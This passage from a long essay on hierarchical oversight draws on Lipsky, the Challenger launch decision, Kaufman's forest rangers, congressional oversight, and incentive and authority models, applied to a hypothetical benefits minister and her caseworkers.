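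Bosses avoided the details partly for lack of time, but not knowing them also let a boss declare later that somebody else had made a mistake. *Moral mazes* (Jackall, 1988) describes a superior who asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem, then keeps telling the subordinate to do better until he produces the plan the superior wanted from the start. The superior never has to hear what harm the plan will do, and so avoids what Jackall called "guilty knowledge".

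If the benefits minister suspected that her savings target could be met only by refusing valid claims, she might prefer not to ask, even if she had time. Under the Ministerial Code she would answer for the refusals anyway, so she would gain less by not knowing. But a minister may still find it easier to keep her job if she can say that nobody told her.

### How caseworkers' routines become policy

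In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) applied this line of thought to benefits offices, schools, courts and police forces. He argued that the staff who deal with the public effectively make policy, whatever legislators and senior officials intended. He thought the gap between orders and work arises because managers and caseworkers have different jobs and so want different things, and that most analysts were wrong to blame poor communication. Managers want results they can show to others, while caseworkers want to get through their cases safely and without conflict, and to keep their freedom to judge each one.

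Front-line staff have discretion because rules cannot settle every case. Senior officials can set the level of a benefit and who qualifies for it, but they cannot write instructions for every fight a police officer might face. The public also wants judges and teachers to take account of the person in front of them. Adding rules may not reduce this discretion. Lipsky wrote that the regulations in most US welfare departments were encyclopaedic and constantly changing, so staff could follow only the most basic ones and applied the rest selectively.

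Caseworkers also have far too many cases. Lipsky cites an observer who found that one court disposed of 72% of its cases in a minute or less. A legal aid lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively work for about a dozen. More money helps only to a limited extent, because demand for a free service tends to grow with the supply. If the benefits agency halved its waiting times, people who had thought a claim wasn't worth the trouble might apply.

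Lipsky described three ways staff cope. They ration the service and simplify their work. They lower their idea of what the job requires. And they come to see some clients as less deserving or beyond help, which makes it easier to accept that those clients get less. Most staff believe they are doing their best in bad conditions, and Lipsky largely agreed.

Agencies seldom need to refuse claims in order to ration services. A welfare office in New York took applications for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. It closed its doors at noon so that it would not admit more applicants than its staff could process that day. Boston housing inspectors telephoned people who had complained at times when those people were likely to be out, and could drop a case after three failed attempts. In one legal aid programme, about 40% of eligible clients with an appointment for the following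 week did not come. Some may no longer have had a problem and others may have given up, but either way the lawyers had fewer clients.

These routines don't change anyone's legal entitlements, but an applicant who cannot reach the office before noon faces a different policy in practice from the one the legislature passed. When thousands of staff adopt similar routines, citizens experience those routines as the policy.

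Official records may not show what staff hide from the top. Lipsky's best evidence comes from the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration, which could treat outpatients only if they needed tests or other care before a planned admission. Doctors put many patients in this category without expecting to admit them. Officials at headquarters who read the lists would have thought these patients were waiting for a bed. Within five months of the Veterans Administration beginning to allow outpatient treatment, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from it to the new outpatient programme. The doctors had been helping their patients, so what staff hide is not always a failing.

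Managers cannot easily solve the problem by checking the files, because the caseworkers write them. They make decisions in private and keep sketchy records that protect them against criticism. A file can prove that a caseworker asked the required questions, but not that her decision suited the claimant. Supervisors may also choose to overlook shortcuts that keep the office running.

Managers count what they can, and staff put their effort into whatever managers count. During the Nixon administration, federal officials audited welfare offices for wrongly accepting applicants, but not for wrongly rejecting them. A caseworker could lower her office's error rate by turning down doubtful claims. If the benefits minister used the same measure, she could see the error rate fall while more people went without money they were owed, even if nobody falsified any figures.

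Lipsky acknowledged that his account describes a tendency with exceptions. Managers can reward cooperative staff with better shifts or a recommendation for promotion. Some jobs, such as traffic duty, leave little discretion. A welfare office in a small, stable city with enough staff might work differently from one in a large city. Public services have also changed since 1980. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* points to the rise of new public management, which brought business methods such as performance targets into government. Software now makes some of the decisions that caseworkers used to make. Lipsky's argument is strongest for work that still combines heavy caseloads with a need for judgement.

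### The Challenger launch

The best-known study of leaders who did not know about the work below them concerns engineers, whose work should have been easier to measure. The space shuttle Challenger took off from Florida at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986 (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing the seven people aboard.

The cause was a leak in one of the two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas, and engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights. They had used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. Hond writes that NASA came to accept the risk because the shuttle kept returning safely.

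Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes a conference call held the evening before the launch, after forecasters predicted an overnight temperature of 22°F (-5.5°C). Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, after which they had found the worst leakage. But they had also found some leakage after a launch at 75°F, and they could not calculate how much the cold mattered. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

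Little of this reached the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the officials did not know about the recent history of O-ring problems, that Thiokol had first advised in writing against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed launching.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decision from NASA's documents and interviews for a 1996 book. The usual story was that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recalls that discovering her own mistakes led her to mistakes in the documentary record, and that her study then became revisionist. She came to believe that the managers had mostly followed the rules.

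Vaughan's explanation starts years before the launch. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring, studied it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. After that, similar damage was no longer unexpected, and slightly worse damage seemed a small step beyond what they had accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers took part in it themselves, and they had an analysis to support each step.

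She used the term "structural secrecy" for how the organisation kept the danger from people outside the booster group. NASA divided its work among specialists, so a senior official who was not an expert on joints had to rely on the group's conclusion. The reporting rules then removed most of the detail. Before each flight, managers briefed the next level up in a series of reviews, and each briefing had to be shorter than the last. The briefings concentrated on what had changed since the previous flight, so a risk the group had already accepted got little or no mention. On the last night, the Marshall managers considered the question settled at their level once Thiokol had changed its recommendation. As they understood the rules, they did not have to report a settled question to their superiors.

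Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* points out that the engineers did speak up, so fear of speaking cannot be the whole explanation. The relevant information never came together in one place, and nobody had to plan to conceal it. Busy leaders also ask for short reports. If the benefits minister wants one page a week on her agency, her officials will leave out every problem they believe they have under control.

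Other investigators put more weight on pressure from managers. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. In the private discussion, a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. On this reading, the managers heard the warning and chose to take the risk. Vaughan acknowledged the pressure but argued that years of tight budgets and schedules had already shaped what everyone at NASA regarded as normal, so managers could give in to the pressure without feeling they were doing wrong.

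Each account explains some of the evidence better than the other. Pressure does not easily explain why the engineers themselves had accepted damaged O-rings on earlier flights. It explains the night before the launch fairly well, because Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas NASA normally required its contractors to prove a launch safe. The difference between the accounts matters for what leaders should do. Punishment may deter managers who gamble knowingly, but Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that it does little to deter people whose workplace has taught them to see a deviation as acceptable.

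### How common such ignorance is

Vaughan studied the Challenger launch because it ended in disaster. Researchers who start from disasters will usually find leaders who had not heard the warnings, since leaders who hear them in time can often prevent the disaster. They would find this whether such ignorance was common or rare across organisations. The launch was the shuttle programme's 25th, and studying it cannot show how many serious problems the same reviews had caught before the first 24.

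Vaughan describes the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia as the result of a gradual slide. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many flights before one piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing in 2003. The second accident gives her theory only limited support, because both happened at NASA and, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, she largely wrote the chapter of the official Columbia report that compares them. She has since compared NASA with air traffic control, which has stayed safe under similar constraints. That comparison can suggest what protects an organisation, but two cases are too few to show how often such slides happen.

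The other studies have similar limits. Gouldner studied one plant and Jackall three organisations, and a different sociologist might have found firms whose managers wanted to hear about problems. Lipsky drew many of his examples from large American cities, where caseloads were heavy and relations with the public were often poor.

Measuring how common the problem is would take a different kind of study. Researchers could choose benefits agencies at random, ask the head of each what share of its refusals were wrong, and then have independent experts decide a sample of the refused claims again. The gap between the two figures would show how far off each leader's estimate was, including in agencies where nothing had gone noticeably wrong.

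## The view that leaders can steer work they do not watch

A leader who never sees a decision may still have settled most of it beforehand. Herbert Simon, the critic of proverbs about spans of control, built a theory of organisation on this idea. *Administrative Behavior* (Simon, 1997; first published in 1947) starts from the fact that people at the top do none of the physical work. For example, a machine gunner fights the battle, and his major affects it only by influencing what the gunner decides to do. Simon thought giving orders was one of several ways to do that.

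He broke each decision down into premises, the assumptions it rests on. Value premises state what the decision is for, and factual premises state what is true and what will work. A caseworker deciding a claim for a disabled child might assume that every entitled family should be paid, that a consultant's letter is good evidence of disability, and that a claim with good evidence needs no home visit. If the minister chose the goal of paying every entitled family, and her department taught the caseworker about medical evidence and wrote the rule on home visits, she has largely determined the decision without ever hearing of the child.

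Some premises reach staff from outside, as orders or advice. Simon said that a subordinate accepts authority when he follows a superior's decision without examining its merits. The subordinate will do this only within a "zone of acceptance" and will disobey orders outside it. Other premises come from within, through loyalty to the organisation, a habit of looking for the most efficient means to a goal, and above all training. Trained staff can reach acceptable decisions alone, so their superiors can check less of their work or none of it. Training suits jobs in which many decisions share the same elements, such as processing benefits claims.

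Training partly answers Williamson's model of control loss, because every recruit can attend the same course, although the trainers may add their own slant. Simon had much less faith in written bulletins, most of which he thought never got from head office to the front line.

He also saw a danger in loyalty, because people tend to attach themselves to their own section and put its welfare above that of the whole organisation. A caseworker devoted to her regional office may help it hide a backlog from the minister.

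### The forest rangers

Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at Yale and later at the Brookings Institution, took Simon's ideas into the field. In *Music of the Squares*, Kaufman (1989) recalls that he chose the US Forest Service almost by accident, because the institute that employed him was studying forestry. He began with one ranger district and later visited five in different parts of the country. He published the study as *The Forest Ranger* in 1960.

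A district ranger fought fires, dealt with companies that wanted to use the forest, and looked after visitors and the land. He worked far from his superiors and close to local people who wanted favours. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* describes the risk that a ranger would "go native" and put his neighbours' wishes above the Forest Service's. Kaufman found that the rangers nevertheless carried out headquarters' policies with remarkable consistency.

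The Service achieved this partly by deciding things in advance. In Kaufman's account, which O'Leary (2009) summarises in *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves*, officials at every level above the rangers made "preformed decisions" for them, and the Service's manual set these out. The Service also selected recruits who would fit in, trained them further after they joined, and moved them often so that they did not become attached to one place. Forestry schools did much of this training before anyone applied for a job. Simon (1989), in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, notes that the Service could count on the schools to send it graduates who already held its values and even knew its standard procedures.

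But the rangers were watched. They filed reports and kept official diaries of their working days. Inspectors visited them, and the public could appeal against their decisions. Rangers were also transferred often, so a successor might soon notice anything a ranger had neglected. Kaufman's study therefore shows that shared premises and checks worked well together, but not how the rangers would have behaved if the Service had kept the training and dropped the diaries.

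The benefits minister could copy the manual, the training and the transfers, but she would find it harder to replace the forestry schools, because no profession supplies her with thousands of recruits who already agree on what a good benefits decision is. Simon pointed out that an organisation whose values differ from those around it has to re-educate each recruit, and staff turnover makes this expensive.

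### The hazards of managerial success

Kaufman found that the Service owed its excellent reputation largely to people it had taught to think alike. He disliked this finding, which reminded him of *Brave New World* and *1984*. He feared that officials would take offence and dispute his facts, so he sent them the descriptive chapters first and the conclusions only after they had approved those chapters. They raised no objections, and he later learned that they had taken the book as a compliment.

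Kaufman's practical worry was that the better the Service became at giving its staff one outlook, the less able it would be to adapt when conditions changed. He called this the hazard of managerial success. Three decades later, Tipple and Wellman described how environmental laws and greater public involvement had opened up the fairly closed world in which the rangers of the 1950s worked. In *Let's Look Again*, Kaufman (2017) wrote that his concern had proved justified.

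He had met good objections along the way. When he drafted a book about rigidity in organisations, younger colleagues at Brookings told him that what he called unthinking habit might be a sensible response to circumstances, or loyalty to a principle. He threw the draft away and started again. He also reasoned that if government agencies adapt badly, many would not last, so he traced a selection over fifty years and found that most were very long-lived.

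That result is less reassuring than it looks, because an agency can survive for decades while doing its job badly. Simon gave a better reply when he argued that a role in an organisation prescribes the premises of decisions and leaves the behaviour open. Caseworkers who have learned to ask what a family needs can respond to a new kind of hardship better than those who have learned only a list of documents. How rigid shared training makes an agency therefore depends on what the training teaches.

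### What headquarters knew, and what chiefs could do

Kaufman next asked whether the Forest Service was unusual in knowing so much about its field staff. A few years earlier, he had written in an encyclopedia entry with Long and Simon that too much went on in modern government for rulers to keep track of it. For *Administrative Feedback* (1973), he and Michael Couzens examined nine federal bureaus and reached a more optimistic conclusion.

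Some of the nine bureaus served the public through their own staff. Their headquarters were quite well informed about what happened in the field, and Kaufman thought their channels for finding out were excellent. The Forest Service was perhaps especially good at following its staff, but it was not alone in being well informed. Other bureaus gave federal money to state or local agencies, which did the work. They watched these agencies only loosely, partly because the law barred them from taking over state and local functions.

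If Kaufman was right, the head of a bureau that does its own work can seldom blame a lack of information when disobedience goes uncorrected. Either somebody at headquarters knew and did nothing, or nobody there had the power to act. This is hard to reconcile with the economists' view that knowledge is lost at each level. It is easier to reconcile with the Challenger launch, since what some managers know may never reach the people at the top. Even good reporting channels can pass on misleading information, as when the hospital doctors Lipsky described sent in admission lists that were complete but misleading.

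For the last of the three studies, *The Administrative Behavior of Federal Bureau Chiefs*, Kaufman spent a year observing six chiefs at work: the heads of the Internal Revenue Service, the Customs Service, the Food and Drug Administration, the Social Security Administration, the Forest Service, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. He had grown up believing that such people were very powerful. By the end he compared their experience to rafting in fast water, where they could make modest adjustments, some of them important, but forces they did not control carried them along.

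Admirers of strong leadership objected to Kaufman's description, and he conceded that he might have seen what he expected to see, or picked unusual chiefs. But the chiefs he studied accepted it. If it is accurate, an organisation can control its staff closely while its current leader controls rather little. The premises that guided the rangers came from statutes, forestry schools and past chiefs, and a new chief inherited all of them.

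The benefits minister would have the same difficulty. Suppose a tenth of her caseworkers leave each year and she redesigns the course for their replacements. After two years, about a fifth of the staff will have taken it, and she may have moved to another department. She could retrain everyone else, but they would bring their old habits to the course. Simon was more hopeful about what a leader can do over time. He compared an executive's stream of small decisions to a trickle of water that slowly wears a channel, since each ruling on a case teaches staff how to handle many later ones.

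### Waiting for complaints

Legislators are even further from the work than ministers. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that the US Congress relied more on "fire alarms" than on "police patrols" to oversee agencies. In a police patrol, Congress inspects agencies on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain. Many scholars had long thought that Congress neglected oversight, but the paper argued that they had overlooked most of it because they were looking for police patrols.

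Magazinnik's lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), explain the reasoning. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they look for credit and avoid blame. A member on patrol spends hours on matters that may not interest any voter. Answering an alarm helps someone who already cares about the problem and may be grateful, and that person or an interest group has already done the work of finding it. Legislators can therefore be expected to prefer alarms, and to keep up their oversight because it takes little effort and wins votes. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are much more accountable to Congress than they appear.

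Alarms are also attractive because they bring publicity. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) contrasts the headlines that alarms produce with the mundane work of routine monitoring. Journalists can raise the alarm too. Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) opens with a July 2019 ProPublica story about a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants.

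Selin's data suggest that Congress oversees the executive far more often and in more ways than scholars had supposed. This supports McCubbins and Schwartz's view that Congress has not neglected oversight, but Congress can oversee agencies often without controlling them. According to the study notes in adambrown.info's *Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that theories like theirs show how Congress could control agencies and then assume that it does. Their theory itself implies that a member will ignore an alarm that offers no electoral reward. Hall and Miler (2008) add that an alarm works only if some legislator decides to intervene, and that researchers know much less about those decisions than about the laws that set up the alarms.

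Relying on alarms also favours people who are able to raise them. Suppose two regions of the benefits agency each wrongly refuse 1,000 claims a year. Half of those claimants appeal in the first region, but only a tenth do in the second, where more of them are ill or speak little English. The minister sees 500 justified complaints from the first region and 100 from the second, and may praise the second for its accuracy. She will hear almost nothing from claimants in either region who were overpaid.

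Making complaints free and easy would help the second region, but it might also bring in so many weak complaints that the minister could not pick out the serious ones. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) addresses this problem with a formal model in which how much a legislature learns depends partly on how hard it is to sound the alarm. If the minister also had experts check a random sample from each region, she would discover the equal error rates and the overpayments too. Patrols and alarms find different things, so the fact that alarms are cheaper does not justify using them alone.

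### Procedures that bind in advance

Complaints usually arrive after the harm. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) argued that elected officials, who can't monitor much, also control agencies through the procedures they impose. A law may require an agency to announce a proposed rule, hear from the people it affects and publish its reasons before the rule takes effect. Those people then learn of the plan in time to fight it, and politicians hear about it while it is still easy to stop.

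The benefits minister could use the same device. Suppose a regulation forbids her agency to stop a payment until the claimant has had 14 days to reply, and a court will restore any payment stopped without notice. Even caseworkers who think the rule is a waste of time have a strong reason to follow it. The minister and her managers don't need to watch, because the claimant and the court check whether the rule was followed. But the rule cannot make a caseworker read the reply with an open mind.

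Officials can also turn procedure to their own ends. In Magazinnik's notes, the political scientist Rachel Potter objects that agencies respond to the procedures they are given, set others themselves, and have the advantage of moving first. Her example is free contraception under American health insurance, which the Department of Health and Human Services established by rule after President Obama's Affordable Care Act left the matter open. People generally credit the act itself, which ran to more than 2,400 pages. The case shows how much even a very long statute leaves to the people who carry it out. It is poor evidence of disobedience, because the department may have done just what the president wanted.

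### Whether staff obey or only agree

The rangers may have followed headquarters because they wanted the same things. Gruber (1986), in *Controlling Bureaucracies*, distinguishes this kind of agreement from control. She argues that if officials happen to do what citizens want, citizens may have less to worry about, but they do not control the officials. One side controls another only if its wishes cause what the other does. This can happen through anticipation, as when a caseworker grants a claim because she expects the minister to overrule a refusal.

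Simon's theory could answer that a leader who selects people for their views, or teaches them those views, has caused their agreement and so has caused what they do. But this kind of control lasts only as long as the leader wants what the staff were chosen or taught to want, so it is tested when she changes her mind or when someone with different aims replaces her.

O'Leary describes a Forest Service employee, Claude Ferguson, who failed that test. He had joined the Service in 1940 and worked in forests in Missouri, Wisconsin, Illinois and Michigan, as its system of transfers intended. In the early 1970s his superior at the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana decided to open trails to motorcycles and other off-road vehicles. Ferguson thought the trails broke the Service's own standards and would ruin fragile soil. He secretly helped a conservation group draft an appeal, and when the regional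 office refused to halt construction, he gave the group an affidavit for a lawsuit. A federal court stopped the trails in October 1974.

Ferguson told a reporter that he was "professionally sick". He was disobeying his superior because of values the Service had spent thirty years encouraging. Training that lets a leader stop watching her staff may also give them grounds to resist her. Whether that is a failure of control depends on whether the leader or the organisation's stated purpose should prevail.

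Ronald Reagan's presidency put thousands of officials in a position similar to Ferguson's, because he came to office in 1981 wanting to reverse much of what their agencies did. Earlier presidents had despaired of making such changes. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly said that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ended up just as it was before. In *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, Golden (2000) studied how senior career staff responded to Reagan at the Environmental Protection Agency, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Food and Nutrition Service, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

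Reagan chose appointees who agreed with his policies instead of relying on persuasion. He placed them well below cabinet level, where they could watch career staff and take over important tasks. According to Golden, a president can make more than 2,300 of these lower-level appointments. Reagan also used the White House budget office to cut agencies' funds and hold back new regulations.

Golden concluded that presidents can control the bureaucracy within limits, and that career officials did not simply obey or resist. Those limits varied with how appointees managed, what each profession expected of its members, and the agency's history. She describes little resistance at the Food and Nutrition Service, where staff had little opportunity for it, and calls the staff of the Civil Rights Division "lawyers who love to argue". Officials' ideas about their own role also mattered. In Simon's terms,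 a civil servant may carry out a policy she dislikes because one of her premises is that elected leaders are entitled to decide policy.

This is better evidence of control than the rangers' harmony, since many of these officials disagreed with the president. But they were also watched a good deal, so it is weaker evidence that leaders can steer work they do not watch. Golden also relied heavily on interviews with career officials, who may prefer to remember themselves as loyal professionals.

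In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates asked why public employees work at all when supervisors can do so little to make them. Their data included surveys of federal employees and observers' records of police officers on duty. Most of the employees worked hard. Their interest in the job and the example and respect of their colleagues explained this better than anything their supervisors did, so Brehm and Gates stressed hiring people who already want to do the work.

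That is reassuring about how hard staff work, but less so about whether they do what leaders want. If supervisors have little influence over staff who like a policy, they probably have little over staff who hate it. A benefits minister who hires caseworkers because they want to help the poor will get hard workers, but they may be slow to apply a cut in benefits.

A model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, which Magazinnik also summarises, suggests that the minister can't easily avoid this by hiring people without opinions. In the model, government pays less than private firms, so the officials who become experts are those who care about policy, and they do so only if they get enough discretion to influence the results. Staff who don't care do the minimum. The minister therefore has to choose between experts with views of their own and compliant clerks who know less. The choice is less stark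 in a real office, where people also learn their jobs out of pride or in hope of promotion.

The rangers' success may have depended on their time as well. In *Questioning Kaufman*, Fleischman argues that an agency's internal structure matters less than how it interacts with politics, including how corrupt a place is and how far the public agrees about the agency's goals. He advises leaders who want reform to find allies in the field as well as change the rules. Kaufman replied that the first part of his book was about the forces pulling rangers apart, including politics. Fleischman's point is still relevant to the benefits agency, because voters disagree sharply about how generous benefits should be and how hard officials should look for fraud, and the minister will recruit her caseworkers from among them.

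## The view that it depends on what can be observed

Some political scientists and economists think that leaders can oversee some kinds of work and not others, depending on how much of the work and its results they can observe. Kaufman found forest rangers who followed headquarters, and Lipsky found welfare staff who in effect made their own policy. Both may have been right, because the work differed. An inspector could walk through a ranger's district and see which trees the loggers had taken, but an inspector reading a welfare file could see only what the caseworker had written.

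### Four kinds of agency

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted agencies into four kinds, according to whether managers can see what their staff do from day to day and whether they can see what difference that work makes.

| Kind | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example | What leaders can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration, paying pensions | Both the work and the results |
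| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | How staff do the work |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Whether staff achieve the goal |
| Coping | No | No | A public school system | Little beyond hiring, resources and the handling of complaints |

Managers at the Social Security Administration can count the pension claims a clerk processes and check whether the right amount arrives on time. A peacetime general can watch soldiers drill and inspect their equipment, but only a war would show whether the training works, so the army has rules for almost everything. Once a war begins, the general often can't see what a platoon is doing, but he soon learns whether it took the hill. He can judge its officers by that result, but has to trust their training to guide what he can't see. The army has become a different kind of organization, although its soldiers and chain of command haven't changed.

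A school head can sit in on a lesson, but the teacher will probably teach differently while she is there. Exam results don't separate what the teacher taught from what pupils learned at home. Wilson expected managers in this position to concentrate on whatever they could count and to hear about the rest through complaints, which tends to cause conflict with their staff.

The benefits agency does more than one kind of work. Paying a flat-rate pension is production, while deciding whether someone with depression can hold down a job is closer to coping, because the interview takes place in private and nobody may ever find out whether the decision was right. The minister could therefore have firm control over pension payments and very little over these assessments.

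The management scholar William Ouchi, whose questionnaires showed that output measures pass up a hierarchy better than observations of behaviour do, had published a similar scheme a decade earlier. He asked whether leaders can measure results and whether they understand how the work produces them. The owner of a fashion shop may not know how a good buyer chooses dresses, but she can see which dresses sell, so she can control the buyer by results. The owner of a tin-can factory knows how workers should run the machines, so he can control their behaviour. The head of a research laboratory often can't measure results or tell how the work produces them, and must rely on the scientists' shared values.

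Leaders can see work without understanding it well enough to judge it. If the minister recorded every interview with claimants, she might still not know which questions bring out the truth. In *Markets, Bureaucracies and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) argued that clans, his term for groups that run on shared values, are efficient when performance is hard to judge but members want much the same things. In his scheme, bureaucracies suit cases where the difficulty of judging performance and the conflict of aims are both moderately high. The scheme has no good arrangement for a minister who cannot judge her staff's work and also disagrees with them about its purpose.

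### What a bonus does to the work nobody counts

Many jobs include some work that a manager can count and some that she can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when an employer rewards only the work she can count. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both effects can occur, because pay influences which parts of the job people work at as well as how hard they work.

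Suppose a benefits caseworker works eight hours a day. Closing a case takes her half an hour, and checking its evidence takes another half hour. She gets 5% of cases wrong if she checks them and 30% if she does not. A right decision is worth £50 to the agency, and a wrong one costs it £100 in appeals and hardship. On a flat salary she has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so she follows her instructions and checks everything. Then the minister introduces a bonus of £5 per closed case, and every hour she moves from checking to closing earns her another £10.

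| | Hours closing | Hours checking | Cases closed | Wrong decisions | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.4 | £340 |
| After, if she moves two hours | 6 | 2 | 12 | 2.6 | £210 |
| After, if she moves all four | 8 | 0 | 16 | 4.8 | £80 |

If the caseworker cares only about the money, she moves all four hours. The minister sees that the number of closed cases has doubled, but not that there are twelve times as many wrong decisions. The day's work is now worth £80, all of which the agency spends on her bonus. A caseworker who takes some pride in accuracy might stop at two hours. The harm also depends on how much each error costs. If a wrong decision cost the agency less than about £41, the extra cases would be worth more than the extra errors cost, before bonuses.

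Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result for a contractor who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain number of hours, so for a fixed fee he will work that many and divide them as she asks. If she adds even a tiny bonus for punctuality, he will spend every hour on finishing on time. A penalty for punctuality would make him ignore the deadline. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind an uncertain income.

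The result is this extreme because the model assumes that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, so the contractor always goes where the money is. In their more general version, the best bonus rate *b* for the part of the job that an employer can measure is

*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured parts is worth to the employer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each part becomes burdensome as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one part adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the error in the measurement. When the two parts compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive, so the bonus should shrink as the unmeasured part becomes more important, and it can fall below zero. When doing one part makes the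 other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured part improves both. This might be true for a caseworker who has to understand a claim properly before she can close it.

An employer who wants to keep the bonus can try to measure quality too. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. In the example, each hour the caseworker moves to closing produces two more closed cases and 1.1 more wrong decisions, so deducting a little over £9 per wrong decision would remove her incentive to move the hour. If experts re-decided a random tenth of her cases, the deduction would have to be about £91 for each error they found. She would then lose £91 about once every 25 working days even if she checked every case, because 5% of checked cases are still wrong.

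The employer can also split the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer does better by giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. The minister could pay a bonus to a team that records changes of address and a plain salary to a team that judges disability claims. If she cannot reward good judgement, she can still forbid distractions. This may explain why salaried officials face more rules about how they spend office hours than sales staff on commission.

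Some evidence from business fits the theory. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. American fast-food companies let franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchise owners have a reason not to neglect the restaurant because they also profit from looking after it. Since these are patterns in how firms choose to pay people, they do not show what happens to the uncounted work when a firm changes the pay.

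### Why an overloaded leader approves what subordinates propose

Even a leader who pays no bonuses has to decide whether to accept what her officials recommend. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models this choice with a superior and a subordinate who face several possible projects. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and some would be disastrous.

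A superior who has studied the projects picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate says. If only the subordinate has studied them, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could lead to disaster and his favourite may also be hers. If neither has studied them, they do nothing. Let *E* be the probability that she is informed, *e* the probability that he is, *p* the probability that they prefer the same project, and *V* her gain from the project she prefers. In the simplest version, where she gains nothing from any other project, her expected gain before the cost of her own study is

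*EV* + (1 − *E*)*epV*

Suppose the benefits minister has to settle 200 questions a year and has time to study 20. Her officials master 80% of the questions and want what she would want in 70% of them. She decides 20 questions herself. On the other 180, her officials bring her a well-founded recommendation for 144, and she signs all of them, including about 43 that she would have decided differently if she had studied them. She has formal authority over all 200 questions, but her officials have real authority over the 144. Signing is still her best choice, given how little she knows. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency makes such approval more likely, because she has less time to look into the matter. (The same could happen when managers approve what an AI system proposes, as Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, suggests.)

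If the minister had time to study more questions, her officials might study fewer. An official gains from mastering a question only if he then gets his way, which happens less often when the minister is well informed, so her ignorance encourages initiative. Contrary to Graicunas's earlier advice, Aghion and Tirole conclude that the superior in their model always does best with somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they can believe that an overloaded superior will not interfere.

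This applies only when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides already know what counts as wrong, and more checking makes people behave better. A caseworker who expects an audit is less likely to divert payments to her cousin. But an official designing a new way to assess claimants may put less thought into it if he expects the minister to replace it with her own.

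It is hard to tell who has real authority in an organisation. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be rejected, so counting how often superiors overrule them is not a reliable measure. If a minister never overrules her officials, they may be anticipating what she wants, or she may be signing whatever they give her.

### Control from headquarters in foreign aid

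Researchers can compare tight and loose control in foreign aid, because many agencies do similar work in the same countries. Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, collected ratings of more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. He argued that agencies under pressure from suspicious legislators need numbers to show those legislators, so their managers control field staff through targets. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID), for example, used about 200 standard indicators, down from 500.

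Honig expected this to do the most harm in unpredictable places, where a plan goes out of date quickly and field staff know things they cannot prove to headquarters. In one of his examples, a minister who supports a training scheme is about to lose his job. An alert aid worker might start involving career civil servants before he leaves, if her agency lets her act on a hunch.

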